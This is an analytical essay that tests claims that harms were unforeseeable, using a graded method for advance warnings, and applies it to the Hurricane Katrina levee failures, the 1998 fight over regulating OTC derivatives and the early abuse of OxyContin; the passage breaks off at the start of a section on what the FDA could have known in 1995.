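# How often harms from new technologies called unforeseeable were documented in advance

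## What it means to call a harm unforeseeable, and how to check the claim

In ordinary speech, an unforeseeable harm is one that nobody could have expected before it happened. Officials and company executives often use this word or a similar one after a new technology has hurt people. They have done so over financial derivatives, prescription opioids, e-cigarettes and social media, and the same argument has now started over artificial intelligence. The claim matters because most people forgive a surprise more easily than a risk that somebody knew about and took anyway. Lawyers use a narrower concept, foreseeability, which depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm.

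A patient reader can often find out whether anyone described a harm in advance, because regulators keep public files, companies keep memos and test results, and scientists publish dated papers. But "unforeseeable" combines several claims, and a document that disproves one may not disprove the others.

### Four statements in one word

Taken literally, "unforeseeable" means that nobody predicted the harm. A single earlier document predicting it is enough to refute that, and it hardly matters whether a senior scientist or a crank wrote it. But the refutation shows little, because people make so many predictions that somebody has probably described nearly every disaster in advance, along with many that never happened.

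Someone who can no longer claim that nobody predicted a harm may instead claim that nobody told whoever made the decision. Refuting this takes evidence that the warning was delivered, such as a distribution list, a reply or a name on an attendance sheet. An old magazine article isn't enough. Delivery is harder to establish in large organisations, because a report can reach a night duty officer and go no further, leaving it unclear whether "the agency" knew.

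A different defence is that the warning arrived but was too vague, or the danger too unlikely, to act on. An agency that gets hundreds of warnings a year cannot act on them all. Refuting this defence requires the text of the warning, the odds people gave the danger at the time, how burdensome the precaution would have been and, if possible, a case where the same body acted on weaker grounds. Even with this evidence, reasonable people can disagree about whether the body should have acted, whereas they cannot really disagree about whether it received the warning.

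Calling a harm unforeseeable can also mean that the knowledge needed to predict it did not yet exist. When true, this is the best excuse of the four. The lack of any prediction does not prove it, because the necessary facts may have been published for years without anyone connecting them. An earlier study, test or accident refutes the claim if a competent person could have used it to work out the harm with the methods of the time. A test that everybody knew how to run but nobody funded arguably counts against the claim too.

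### Unanticipated and unintended

"The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", published by the sociologist Robert K. Merton in 1936, is the classic treatment of the subject. It lists five reasons why people who act on purpose, and especially organisations with declared aims and procedures, get results they did not expect. The first is ignorance, including of things people could have found out, because gaining knowledge takes time and money. The second is error, such as repeating a method that worked before in circumstances where it no longer does. The third, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider the others. The fourth is basic values, which can have a similar effect because a person who feels bound to act in a certain way may not ask what will follow. The fifth is a public forecast that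 turns out wrong because people hear it and change their behaviour.

Only part of the first cause supports the claim that the knowledge did not exist. A firm driven by immediate interest could have seen the harm but had a reason not to look.

In his later work, Merton began to use "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably, and most social scientists followed him. Frank de Zwart objected in 2015 that an unanticipated result is always unintended, but people can anticipate results they do not intend. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, may expect some unwanted side effects but judge the cure worth them. De Zwart calls such results "permitted outcomes". One of his cases is the Vietnam War, which many Americans thought their presidents had stumbled into step by step. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the decisions, found that military and civilian specialists had told the presidents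 in striking detail what would happen, and that the presidents went ahead because the alternatives looked worse.

De Zwart thinks people still confuse unintended consequences with unanticipated ones partly because the confusion suits them. Rulers avoid a painful discussion of choices they made knowingly, and analysts get to reveal something nobody had noticed. He grants that one has to test case by case whether the decision-makers foresaw the result. Singh and Kotasthane (2017), in *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones*, have since adapted his distinction as a framework for policy. *Unintended by Design* argues that people in technology design use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns. A company's statement that it never intended a harm is therefore no evidence that it did not expect the harm.

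### A test in six steps

1. Date the claim of surprise and quote it. A claim of surprise is a dated public statement in which an official or company denies having foreseen a harm, or denies that anyone could have. The exact words matter because speakers tend to amend them later.
2. Fix the kind of harm before reading any warnings. If the description is too broad ("something will go wrong at the banks"), every grumble counts as a prophecy. If it is too narrow, nothing will ever match.
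3. Search the records that existed beforehand for an advance warning: a dated document, from before the harm became widespread, that names that kind of harm as a possible result of the technology. Later recollections do not qualify, given hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once one knows that it happened.
4. Grade the specificity of each warning, meaning how much detail it contains. At grade 1 the author names the kind of harm. At grade 2 the author also explains how it would come about, and at grade 3 adds its scale, its victims or its timing. A detailed warning can still be wrong in its details.
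5. Establish receipt, that is, whether the warning demonstrably reached the person or body that later claimed surprise.
6. Note what the recipient did about it. Someone who took a sensible precaution that failed is in a different position from someone who filed the warning and forgot it.

Two kinds of record are especially useful for steps three and five. A docket is the public file of a court case or a rulemaking (the procedure an agency uses to write a binding rule). It contains the proposal, the comments or briefs, and the evidence. Officials date each item as it comes in, so a docket can show when someone gave a warning and which body received it.

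A filing is a document that a person or company is legally required to submit to a court or regulator, such as a listed company's annual report to its securities regulator. A filing is fair evidence of what the filer knew because false statements in it can bring penalties, but cautious lawyers also pad filings with every risk they can think of.

### The levees of New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and flooded most of New Orleans, a city that lies largely below sea level behind levees and floodwalls. On 1 September, President George W. Bush told ABC's *Good Morning America*, "I don't think anybody anticipated the breach of the levees" (Salon, 2005). Salon's writer suggested the same day that Bush might have been carefully distinguishing a breach, where the levee breaks, from water running over the top.

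On 12 September, when a reporter asked whether advisers had misinformed him, Bush said his remark had referred to the relief just after the storm passed, when people on the air were saying that the city had dodged a bullet (*Remarks on the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, 2005). "Of course, there were plans in case the levee had been breached," he added. The White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2006) lends this explanation some support by quoting Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, who told a conference call during the storm that the levee had not broken. But the explanation fits his original words badly. In the original interview he went on to say that people did anticipate a serious storm, and that contrast only makes sense if he was talking about expectations before the storm arrived.

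Read fairly, the claim is that nobody expected the levees to break. At a hearing in January 2006, Senator Joseph Lieberman contrasted it with a planning exercise called Hurricane Pam (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006). Madhu Beriwal's company IEM ran the exercise for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, said that some 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge from 16 to 23 July 2004 to plan for an invented storm, a slow Category 3 hurricane that brought 20 inches of rain and left 10 to 20 feet of water in the city. IEM gave them the consequences it had calculated beforehand, including 1.1 million residents displaced and 61,290 people dead.

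Beriwal also gave the senators a table comparing forecasts with outcomes. Some forecasts were close. Katrina put up to 20 feet of water in parts of New Orleans and cut off power to 881,400 people in the state, where IEM had expected 786,359. The forecast of deaths was far too high. Louisiana had reported about 1,100 deaths by then, with more than 3,000 people still missing. Beriwal attributed the difference to evacuation, since 80 to 90 per cent of residents left and the planners had assumed 36 per cent would. For the levees, the table lists overtopping as the forecast and breaching as the outcome.

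That mismatch was deliberate. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, said that FEMA had reduced the money for the exercise, and that the state agency had then chosen to leave out evacuation before landfall and the possibility that the levees might break. Pam therefore did not forecast a breach. The decision to leave out breaches is better evidence against Bush's claim than the exercise itself, because planners can't choose to exclude a possibility that nobody has thought of.

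In March 2006, journalists faced the question of whether a forecast that water would flow over levees also counted as a forecast that the levees would break. The Associated Press had reported that officials warned Bush, the day before Hurricane Katrina's landfall, that the storm could breach the levees. CBS News' *CBSNews.com Clarifies Levees Story* reprints the AP's later clarification that the Army Corps of Engineers, which built the levees, uses "breach" to mean a hole, and that the officials had spoken only of water coming over the top. The CBS writer thought the difference mattered little, because a levee with water pouring over it has already failed in its purpose.

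For an emergency planner the CBS writer is right, because people need boats, shelters and hospitals in 20 feet of water however it got there. Overtopping can also cause a breach, since water that runs over an earth bank erodes it and can open a hole. But the two call for different work. Overtopping stops when the surge drops, while a hole lets the lake in until the water levels match or somebody plugs it. Engineers later agreed that the floodwalls along two of the city's drainage canals, at 17th Street and London Avenue, gave way before the water reached their tops. Collins, opening a U.S. Senate hearing on why the levees failed, called this unanticipated and "something much more catastrophic" than overtopping. Pam's scenario was about a storm too big for the defences, so it would not have led readers to check whether the walls could hold water that stayed below their tops.

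The answer depends on which harm is specified in step two. Pam is a grade 3 advance warning of the city flooding, but it is not a warning of the levees breaking, which is what Bush spoke of.

Other documents do describe levee breaches. The House of Representatives' report on the storm, *A Failure of Initiative*, quotes the Corps's own account of Hurricane Betsy, which flooded parts of the city in 1965 through "overtopping and breaching" of the levees. It also quotes the Corps's August 2000 plan for draining New Orleans after a flood, in which the Corps expected severe erosion "and perhaps complete breaches" if a great storm overran the whole system. The plan is grade 2, with a mechanism. So is the account that Joseph Suhayda, an engineer at Louisiana State University, gave the *Times-Picayune* in 2002 of a levee eroding and the gap growing wider, although he said that nobody expected it.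 *Is Bush to Blame for New Orleans Flooding?* (Barge 2005) quotes both Suhayda and a Corps manager who said "We never did think they would actually be breached." Bush was more or less repeating what many of the engineers believed, but his statement that nobody had anticipated a breach was still false.

It is less clear who received the warnings. *Government Response*, the White House chapter of the Senate committee's own report on Hurricane Katrina, suggests that a White House aide attended the Hurricane Pam exercise and that Bush joined a video call on 28 August. On that call the director of the National Hurricane Center said he could not tell whether water would top the levees but called it "a very, very grave concern". Bush asked no questions. According to Lieberman, the White House Situation Room received a Homeland Security report at 1:47 a.m. on 29 August, hours before landfall, that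 predicted "severe flooding and/or levee breaching" and a city under water for weeks or months. The White House as an office was therefore warned, but it is not established whether anyone told Bush personally. Lieberman complained that the White House had released only a very small portion of the documents he wanted.

Before the storm, Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana and urged Blanco to order an evacuation. Rescue crews used an idea from Pam, taking people off roofs to the nearest high ground first and moving them on later. Work on the levees had gone more slowly. According to Barge, the Corps asked for $22.5 million for the Lake Pontchartrain defences for fiscal 2005, Bush's budget included $3.9 million, and Congress settled on $5.5 million. The Corps replied that even the finished project would have stopped only a fast-moving Category 3 storm. That is a reasonable answer about overtopping,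 but it does not explain why canal walls failed while the water was still below their tops.

The defence that the knowledge did not yet exist is also in doubt for those walls. The campaign group behind *Levee Exhibit with Photos* contends that the Corps misread its own field test of 1985 to 1988 and, to save $100 million, drove the steel sheets under the 17th Street wall no deeper than 17 feet when the ground required 31 to 46. The group is a party to the dispute, so its account needs checking against the test itself. A less partisan source is a 1998 ruling by the Corps's Board of Contract Appeals, described in NBC News' *New Orleans levee reported weak in 1990s*. The judge recorded that Pittman Construction, which built the wall, had told the Corps that the soil and foundation were "not of sufficient strength, rigidity and stability". Pittman was in a contract dispute and had its own reasons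 to blame the ground. The words NBC quotes also don't forecast a flood, so the complaint falls short even of grade 1. It was still closer to what happened at the 17th Street Canal than anything in Hurricane Pam.

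## Derivatives and the warnings in a 1998 rulemaking docket

The American regulators who argued about financial derivatives in 1998 left a fuller record than the planners of Hurricane Pam, because much of the argument took place in a docket and in testimony to Congress. Robert Rubin and Alan Greenspan, who both appear in that record, expressed surprise in 2008 when the financial system nearly collapsed.

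A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, a currency or an interest rate. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and pays each of them even if the other defaults. An over-the-counter (OTC) derivative is a private contract between two parties. A common type is the interest-rate swap, in which a firm that owes a variable rate on its debts pays a bank a fixed rate and gets the variable rate in return. The swap protects the firm from rising interest rates but exposes it to the risk that the bank won't pay, which traders call counterparty risk.

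A credit default swap is an OTC derivative that works much like insurance on a loan. Suppose a bank holds $10 million of a builder's bonds, and an insurer agrees, for $100,000 a year, to cover the bank's loss if the builder defaults. If the builder fails and its bondholders get back 40 cents on the dollar, the insurer owes the bank $6 million. If the insurer sells the same protection on 500 builders, it collects $50 million a year. Its contracts then have a notional value (face amount) of $5 billion, although it would owe only $3 billion if every builder failed. The insurer keeps $44 million in an ordinary year when one builder fails, but owes $300 million in a housing slump when 50 fail. If it has only $100 million, each bank it owes gets $2 million instead of $6 million, and some of those banks may then be unable to pay their own debts.

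### The claims of surprise

Rubin was Treasury Secretary until 1999 and was working at Citigroup by 2008. On 14 March that year, the day the Federal Reserve made an emergency loan to keep the investment bank Bear Stearns alive, he opened a Washington discussion of home foreclosures. According to the transcript, the Hamilton Project's *Addressing the Foreclosure Crisis* (2008), he said that "few if any anticipated a serious likelihood of the complex of factors" then hurting the credit markets.

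People usually quote a blunter version, that few if any people anticipated "the sort of meltdown" under way. Those words come from a blog post by the economist Dean Baker, published the same day. Baker put quotation marks only around "few, if any" and paraphrased the rest, but later writers attributed the whole sentence to Rubin. The difference matters because Rubin had just acknowledged that quite a number of commentators had raised the possibility of excesses in the markets, and that people had discussed it at his own Hamilton Project. He claimed only that hardly anyone thought this particular combination likely.

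Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, testified before the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on 23 October 2008. The full record of the hearing is *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010). Greenspan said that those who had relied on the self-interest of lenders to protect shareholders, "myself especially, are in a state of shocked disbelief". In his view, firms' monitoring of the firms they deal with was a central pillar of financial markets, and it had failed. He said he had warned in 2005 of dire consequences from a long period in which investors underpriced risk, but that the crisis was much broader than he had imagined. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, read out Greenspan's statements against regulating derivatives from 1994, 1997 and 2002 and asked whether he had been wrong, and Greenspan answered, "Partially."

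A third claim is about derivatives directly. Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy and then his successor at the Treasury, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up in 2009, that the risks "could not necessarily have been foreseen years ago" but that by 2008 the rules were plainly inadequate. The quoted words are from the commission's summary, as reproduced in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, and may be a little stronger or weaker than what he said.

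A relevant warning in the 1998 papers would describe a large firm that cannot pay on its OTC derivatives, firms dealing with it that did not know how exposed they were, and damage that spreads. A fall in house prices followed by a recession is a different harm, and mostly different people predicted it.

### What the CFTC asked

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures exchanges, exempted many swaps from most of its rules in 1993 but kept its powers against fraud and manipulation. On 7 May 1998, under its chairperson Brooksley Born, it issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release containing 75 numbered questions. An agency uses a concept release to ask for comments before deciding whether to propose anything.

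Eight of the questions concern clearing. The 1993 exemption did not cover swaps that went through a clearing house, and the CFTC now asked whether it should permit clearing, for which products, and with what membership standards and risk controls. It thought clearing would reduce counterparty risk but concentrate the remaining risk in the clearing house.

Three questions concern capital, the owners' money that a firm keeps to absorb losses. The CFTC imposed no capital requirements on derivatives dealers and wrote that such requirements "may be unnecessary", because the customers were sophisticated and other regulators already set capital standards for many of the firms. It also asked whether credit ratings gave enough assurance that a dealer could pay. Ten years later Greenspan told the House that "unrealistically positive" ratings had been at the core of the problem, although he meant ratings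 of mortgage securities, not dealers.

The only question asked about reporting is whether the CFTC should require reports, and if so, of what and from whom. The CFTC's only regular information about the OTC market came from a handful of large investment firms that volunteered quarterly figures. Each firm listed its 20 biggest exposures without naming the customers, so a regulator could not have told whether several firms were exposed to the same one.

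According to the release, the interest-rate and currency contracts covered by an industry survey had a notional value of $28.733 trillion by mid-1997, up 154 per cent since the end of 1994. Their market value was about 3 per cent of that, or some $860 billion. A footnote mentions 360 substantial losses by end-users (the companies, pension funds and local governments that buy derivatives from dealers). The CFTC took the number from a 1997 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and added that buyers had complained of sales practices in 209 of the cases.

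Most of the evidence of harm in the CFTC's release is about customers whom dealers had misled or who had not understood what they bought. The CFTC forecast no crisis in the release and never mentioned credit default swaps. It brought up systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads through the financial system, only in passing, for instance in a footnote listing dangers it had identified in a 1993 study, among them a lack of transparency and the concentration of trading in a few large dealers. The CFTC had concluded in that study that the rules needed no fundamental change. In the release, it said that it had no preconceived result and was as open to loosening the rules as to tightening them. Barbara Holum, one of the four commissioners, still dissented because she thought some of the questions might not apply to an over-the-counter market at all.

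### How the other regulators and the industry replied

Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), replied within hours. In a joint statement, they expressed "grave concerns" about the release and its possible consequences, questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction, and worried that the release would make the legal status of existing contracts uncertain. If a court decided that swaps were futures, contracts made off an exchange might be illegal, and the losing side could refuse to pay. This legal risk was real, though the CFTC had written that the release changed nothing about any existing contract.

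Born, Rubin, Greenspan, Summers and Levitt had discussed Born's plan at a meeting in April 1998. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found handwritten notes of the meeting among the papers of the Clinton Presidential Library. Nobody knows who took the notes or how close they are to the exact words. According to the notes, Rubin said the financial community was "petrified" and that if Born went ahead the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. He also said he did not disagree with the substance of what she was doing. Greenspan feared that regulation would suppress the business or drive it to London, and that regulators could not "put [the] cork back in [the] bottle". In these passages the officials mostly discuss the danger of regulating derivatives and say little about the danger of the derivatives themselves.

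Yet Greenspan had considered that danger too. *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, Born's testimony to the House banking committee on 24 July 1998, quoted a remark he had made on 7 May, the day of the joint statement. He said the market had grown up in a period of unparalleled prosperity with remarkably small losses, so nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was "until we have it really tested. And eventually that's going to happen."

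Greenspan's 1998 remark that these transactions were untested in a down market is close to the explanation of the crisis he gave the House in 2008. He said then that the risk models had failed because people had fed them data from only two decades, "a period of euphoria", and that data from periods of stress would have led to much higher capital requirements. Sarah Rosen, an adviser on the White House's National Economic Council, noted in her 1998 comments on the Treasury's draft testimony that even Greenspan had made this point. She thought the Treasury had made only a cursory nod at the concerns.

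In July, Born mainly wanted to stop H.R. 4062, a bill that would have barred the CFTC from acting on swaps without the Treasury Secretary's approval. She did not predict a crisis, but said that if one came, the CFTC would be unable to act, and that for part of the market no other agency had the power to step in. She pointed to losses already under way in Asia, citing a press report that J.P. Morgan had $659 million of nonperforming assets, 90 per cent of them defaults by Asian derivatives customers. She also insisted that the CFTC had formed no view on whether new rules were needed.

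The trade associations sent their comments in the autumn. The Investment Company Institute's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998) presents the view of mutual funds, which used derivatives to manage portfolio risk. The institute feared that legal uncertainty would push the market abroad, where funds would have to evaluate foreign law and the soundness of foreign firms. It added that the SEC already regulated mutual funds heavily, and it asked the CFTC to stop until Congress and the other regulators agreed on what to do. It did not assess whether OTC derivatives could endanger the financial system.

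The Securities Industry Association, which represented Wall Street's dealers, was much more combative in its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998). It denied that the CFTC had jurisdiction and attacked the agency's evidence. It pointed out that many of the famous losses did not involve OTC derivatives. Unauthorised trades on a regulated futures exchange had bankrupted Barings, and Orange County had lost its money on securities. The association also said that the GAO's 360 losses included mortgage-backed securities and other products, and that only 18 of the 209 complaints about sales practices involved OTC derivatives, with a single dealer accounting for nine of the 18.

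The association was largely right about this. The CFTC had admitted in a footnote that some of the losses involved products not covered by the law it administered, but it used the totals anyway. The 360 figure is therefore weak evidence even for the harm it was supposed to illustrate, and it has little bearing on the 2008 crisis.

The association also argued against regulation on the grounds that no loss had yet spread from one institution to others. Greenspan's remark in May is a good answer, because a market that has never been through bad times will not have produced such a loss, whether or not it is safe. By the time the association signed its letter on 13 October, something similar had nearly happened.

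### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for wealthy people. On 23 September 1998 the Treasury told the CFTC that the fund was in trouble. Testifying to the House banking committee on 1 October, Born cited press reports that the fund had less than $1 billion of capital left, had bought as much as $125 billion of securities, and had derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion (CFTC 1998). In a rescue arranged by the Federal Reserve, the fund's largest creditors, afraid that it was about to default, put in about $3.6 billion and took 90 per cent of the fund.

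Here Born did explain how a derivatives position could hurt the whole economy. The CFTC had received daily reports of LTCM's positions on futures exchanges, but no federal regulator received any on its OTC derivatives, so a firm could take positions that threatened the economy without any agency knowing. LTCM had refused to give its swap counterparties any initial margin, the deposit that covers a possible default. Those counterparties apparently did not know how much it had borrowed from others, so they "unknowingly extended enormous credit to it". She compared this borrowing to the borrowing against shares that contributed to the Great Depression, and said it might pose "grave dangers to our economy". She said nobody could know whether other firms were in the same position, because firms did not have to report their OTC derivatives positions.

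Her most striking figure, that LTCM's derivatives had a notional value of up to 1,300 times its capital, exaggerates the danger, since notional values are far larger than the sums at risk. The Securities Industry Association had better objections. It said that LTCM had borrowed most of its money through ordinary debt, had lost most of it on securities, and could have taken on two or three times as much leverage on the futures exchanges that the CFTC already supervised. It added that the CFTC could have demanded any information it wanted because LTCM was registered with it. But that power was of limited use if the CFTC had no reason to suspect a problem, and the association had no real answer to the fact that LTCM's own creditors had misjudged the fund.

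In the same testimony, Born said Congress was about to bar the CFTC from proposing new rules on swaps until 30 March 1999. Legislators had attached the moratorium to an agricultural spending bill, which became law that October. Congress said it wanted to give the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which included the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, more time to study the subject.

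The group reported on LTCM in 1999 and recommended a few modest reforms. While officials were drafting that report, the economist Douglas Elmendorf, then at the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, suggested emphasising that financial innovation had outrun the existing rules. In a memo quoted by the Project On Government Oversight, he wrote that he was not sure how much of the story this was, but that it was convenient because "it absolves us of regulating badly in the past". Officials rarely put this in writing, and the memo is probably a reason to be cautious about claims that a new technology moved too fast for its regulators.

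Born left the CFTC in June 1999. In November the Working Group, whose members included Summers, Greenspan and Levitt, recommended excluding many financial derivatives from the CFTC's oversight. Congress did roughly that in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Bill Clinton signed in December 2000. The Inquiry Commission later wrote that the act "effectively shielded OTC derivatives from virtually all regulation or oversight". It also reported that the notional value of the market grew from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008.

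That September the government rescued the insurance company AIG, which had sold credit default swaps like the insurer in the example. The swaps exposed AIG to $79 billion of mortgage products that were losing value. Clinton said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and he had been wrong to listen to them.

### Who predicted the crash, and who predicted a different one

Born warned about how traders did business, with nothing to say about house prices. The best-known list of people who did foresee the housing crash comes from Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, admitted a forecaster only on four conditions:

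- The forecaster explained how he or she had reached the conclusion.
- The forecast went beyond a fall in house prices, and included an analysis of how this would lead to a recession.
- The forecaster had made the prediction personally and in public.
- The prediction had some timing attached to it.

Twelve people passed, including Baker, Robert Shiller of Yale, Nouriel Roubini of New York University and the British economist Wynne Godley. Some of their forecasts were quite precise. Fred Harrison, a British commentator, wrote in 2005 that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008. Baker forecast in November 2006 that the economy would shrink and lose 1.2 million jobs over the following year. The recession officially began in December 2007.

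Bezemer knew that a forecaster who always makes the same prediction will sometimes be right, and that people remember the hits and forget the misses. To guard against this, he looked for a shared theory. Lucky guessers should have reasoned in many different ways, but he found that the twelve had reasoned in much the same way, by tracking how fast debts were growing and whether incomes could support them. The official forecasters mostly used models that left out these balance sheets.

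The safeguard is clever but incomplete, because people who share a theory can be wrong together. Bezemer also did not count the forecasters who reasoned from debt and predicted crashes that never came, a problem in every case of this kind. Several of the twelve were early or partly wrong. In 2003 Jakob Brøchner Madsen was announcing the worst recession since the Second World War, and Baker sold his Washington apartment in 2004, more than a year before prices in the neighbourhood peaked. In 2006 Stephen Keen said that Australia would be in recession before it got its debts under control. Official forecasts seemed to support him when Bezemer wrote, but Australia came through the crisis without a recession.

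Bezemer also left out two people who had come nearer to describing how the markets would fail, because neither gave a date, as his fourth condition required. Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago argued in 2005 that the incentives in deregulated financial markets endangered the economy. Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements suggested in 2004 that the growth of tradable instruments might make a sudden shortage of cash more likely. Rajan's case is relevant to whether warnings were received, because he gave his paper at a Federal Reserve symposium on the lessons of the Greenspan era.

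Many of the most influential economists were worried instead about American dependence on foreign lending, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis*. The United States was running large trade and budget deficits, and Asian governments, above all China's, were lending it trillions of dollars. The economists feared that if these governments suddenly sold their American debt, the dollar would fall and US interest rates would jump. Paul Krugman warned of a rough passage, and Summers called the relationship a "balance of financial terror."

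China did not sell. When the panic came, investors everywhere wanted US government debt, and the dollar rose. The financial system nearly failed because lending between banks collapsed, largely between Wall Street and Europe. Economists studying trade had little chance of seeing it, because American and European banks were lending to each other on a scale that the trade figures did not reflect.

One could argue that the economists' warnings helped prevent the dollar crisis, since the Treasury worked hard in 2008 to reassure Beijing. This would be an example of the last of Merton's five causes, a forecast that fails because people act on it. Either way, Summers was concerned about financial danger but looked for it in the wrong place. That makes his claim that the risks of derivatives could not necessarily have been foreseen more believable as a description of his own thinking, but it does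 little to show that nobody could have foreseen them.

### How much the derivatives mattered

In January 2011 the Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis had been avoidable, that financiers and regulators had ignored warnings, and that OTC derivatives had contributed significantly. Only the six of its ten members chosen by Democrats signed the report. One of them was Born, so the finding on derivatives is to some extent her judgement on her own case.

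The four Republican appointees dissented. Three of them, Bill Thomas, Keith Hennessey and Douglas Holtz-Eakin, listed ten essential causes, starting with a credit bubble and a housing bubble, and left out the deregulation of derivatives. They thought the majority had blamed American rules too much, because European banks under different rules had failed too. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. He argued that the commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps spread the crisis between firms, and that AIG, the one company the swaps had brought down, was an exception.

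If Wallison was right, the danger Born warned of did little damage. But Christopher Cox, a Republican whom President Bush had appointed to chair the SEC, told the House in October 2008 that credit default swaps had multiplied the risk from bad mortgages "by orders of magnitude" and had spread the effects through the financial system. He asked Congress to close the gap that the 2000 act had left. The most plausible reading is that bad mortgages would have caused a serious recession without any derivatives, but that derivatives made the panic worse in the way Born had described, because nobody could tell which firms were exposed to AIG and others like it.

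### Specificity and receipt

| Warning | Harm named | Grade | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC, concept release, May 1998 | Losses to end-users; systemic risk in passing | 1 for end-users' losses, none for a crisis | Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt answered the same day |
| Greenspan's remark, May 1998 | An untested market that may prove vulnerable | 1 at most | His own words |
| Born, July 1998 | A crisis in the OTC market with no agency able to act | 1 | House banking committee |
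| CFTC, testimony on LTCM, October 1998 | Hidden, highly leveraged positions that endanger the economy | 2 | House banking committee; the Working Group then studied the same case |
| The most precise of the twelve in Bezemer, 2005 to 2007 | Housing crash and recession | 3 | Published, but delivery to officials not shown |

Greenspan's claim fits this record worst. He said in 2008 that he was shocked to find lenders failing to watch the firms they dealt with. LTCM's lenders had failed in the same way ten years earlier, the Federal Reserve had arranged the rescue, and Born had described the failure to Congress within days. Nobody can show that Greenspan read her testimony, but he knew the case at first hand.

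Rubin's narrower claim mostly holds up. None of these documents connects the housing crash with the derivatives, so he may well be right that few people thought the combination likely. But he can't say that nobody had raised the parts with him. He was at the April 1998 meeting, and in 2008 he acknowledged that he had heard people talk about excesses in the markets.

Besides claiming surprise, he told the Inquiry Commission that he had not been opposed to regulating derivatives, and that the financial industry's opposition had been insurmountable while he was at the Treasury. The notes from April 1998 are consistent with the first claim, since they record him agreeing with the substance of what Born wanted to do. They also record him promising to state publicly that she had no authority to do it.

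## Opioids and the warnings in approval files, journals and sales notes

Warnings about the painkiller OxyContin were less accessible than regulators' largely public arguments about derivatives. They were in places such as the drug's approval file and the notes that sales representatives wrote after visiting doctors, and some became public only because prosecutors collected them.

OxyContin is a tablet of oxycodone, an opioid, which relieves pain by acting on the same receptors as morphine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 12 December 1995. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, was a private Connecticut company owned by the Sackler family. Doctors wrote about 317,000 OxyContin prescriptions in 1996 and 7.2 million in 2002, according to *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. In *Origins of an Epidemic* (2018), the New York Times reporter Barry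 Meier wrote that more than 200,000 Americans had died over two decades from overdoses involving prescription opioids, of which OxyContin was only one.

### How a controlled-release tablet works

An ordinary oxycodone tablet dissolves quickly, so the amount of drug in the blood rises and then falls, and the patient needs another tablet after about six hours. A controlled-release tablet holds the drug in a material that releases it gradually over twelve hours, so the tablet has to contain more. In one of Purdue's studies, some patients took 5 milligrams of ordinary oxycodone every six hours and others took 10 milligrams of OxyContin every twelve. Purdue later sold a 160-milligram tablet, which contained as much oxycodone as 32 of those 5-milligram doses.

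Crushing an OxyContin tablet destroys the material that slows the drug's release. According to Jenkins (2002), who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, all the oxycodone is then released at once, and a person who snorts or injects the powder may take a lethal dose, especially without the tolerance that regular opioid users build up. Drug users generally want a fast rise in the blood level, which they feel as a rush. Crushing therefore turns the tablet from a poor choice for them into an unusually good one, because it contains several doses.

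### What the FDA and Purdue said they had not expected

On 12 February 2002, two years after newspapers began to report people crushing OxyContin, Jenkins told a Senate committee that the FDA had known that injecting a crushed tablet could kill. But he said it did not anticipate, "nor did anyone suggest", that crushing the drug to inject or snort it would become widespread and lead to a high level of abuse. In September 2005 the FDA (2005) repeated the sentence almost word for word to another congressional panel, adding "at the time" after "suggest".

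Paul Goldenheim, Purdue's top medical officer, testified in 2001 that "everyone was taken by surprise by what happened" and that for the first four years the company "did not hear of any particular problem". In a written statement to the Senate committee, Goldenheim (2002) answered no under the heading "Could Purdue have foreseen the problem?" Purdue had been selling MS Contin, a controlled-release morphine tablet, since 1984, and he said there had been "no unusual signals" that abusers would find such a tablet particularly attractive. He wrote that nobody had anticipated "the extent of this problem".

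The FDA's claim is mostly about the scale of abuse. It was well known that people could abuse oxycodone, which is why the law put it in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled category of drugs that doctors may prescribe. Refuting the FDA's sentence as worded would take a grade 3 warning, in this case a statement before the approval that large numbers of people would crush these tablets. Goldenheim's 2001 claim is easier to check because it is partly about whether Purdue heard of a problem between 1996 and 2000.

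The harm considered here is people crushing controlled-release opioids to snort or inject them. Dependence among patients who swallow the tablets as prescribed is a separate harm with its own records.

### What the FDA could have known in 1995

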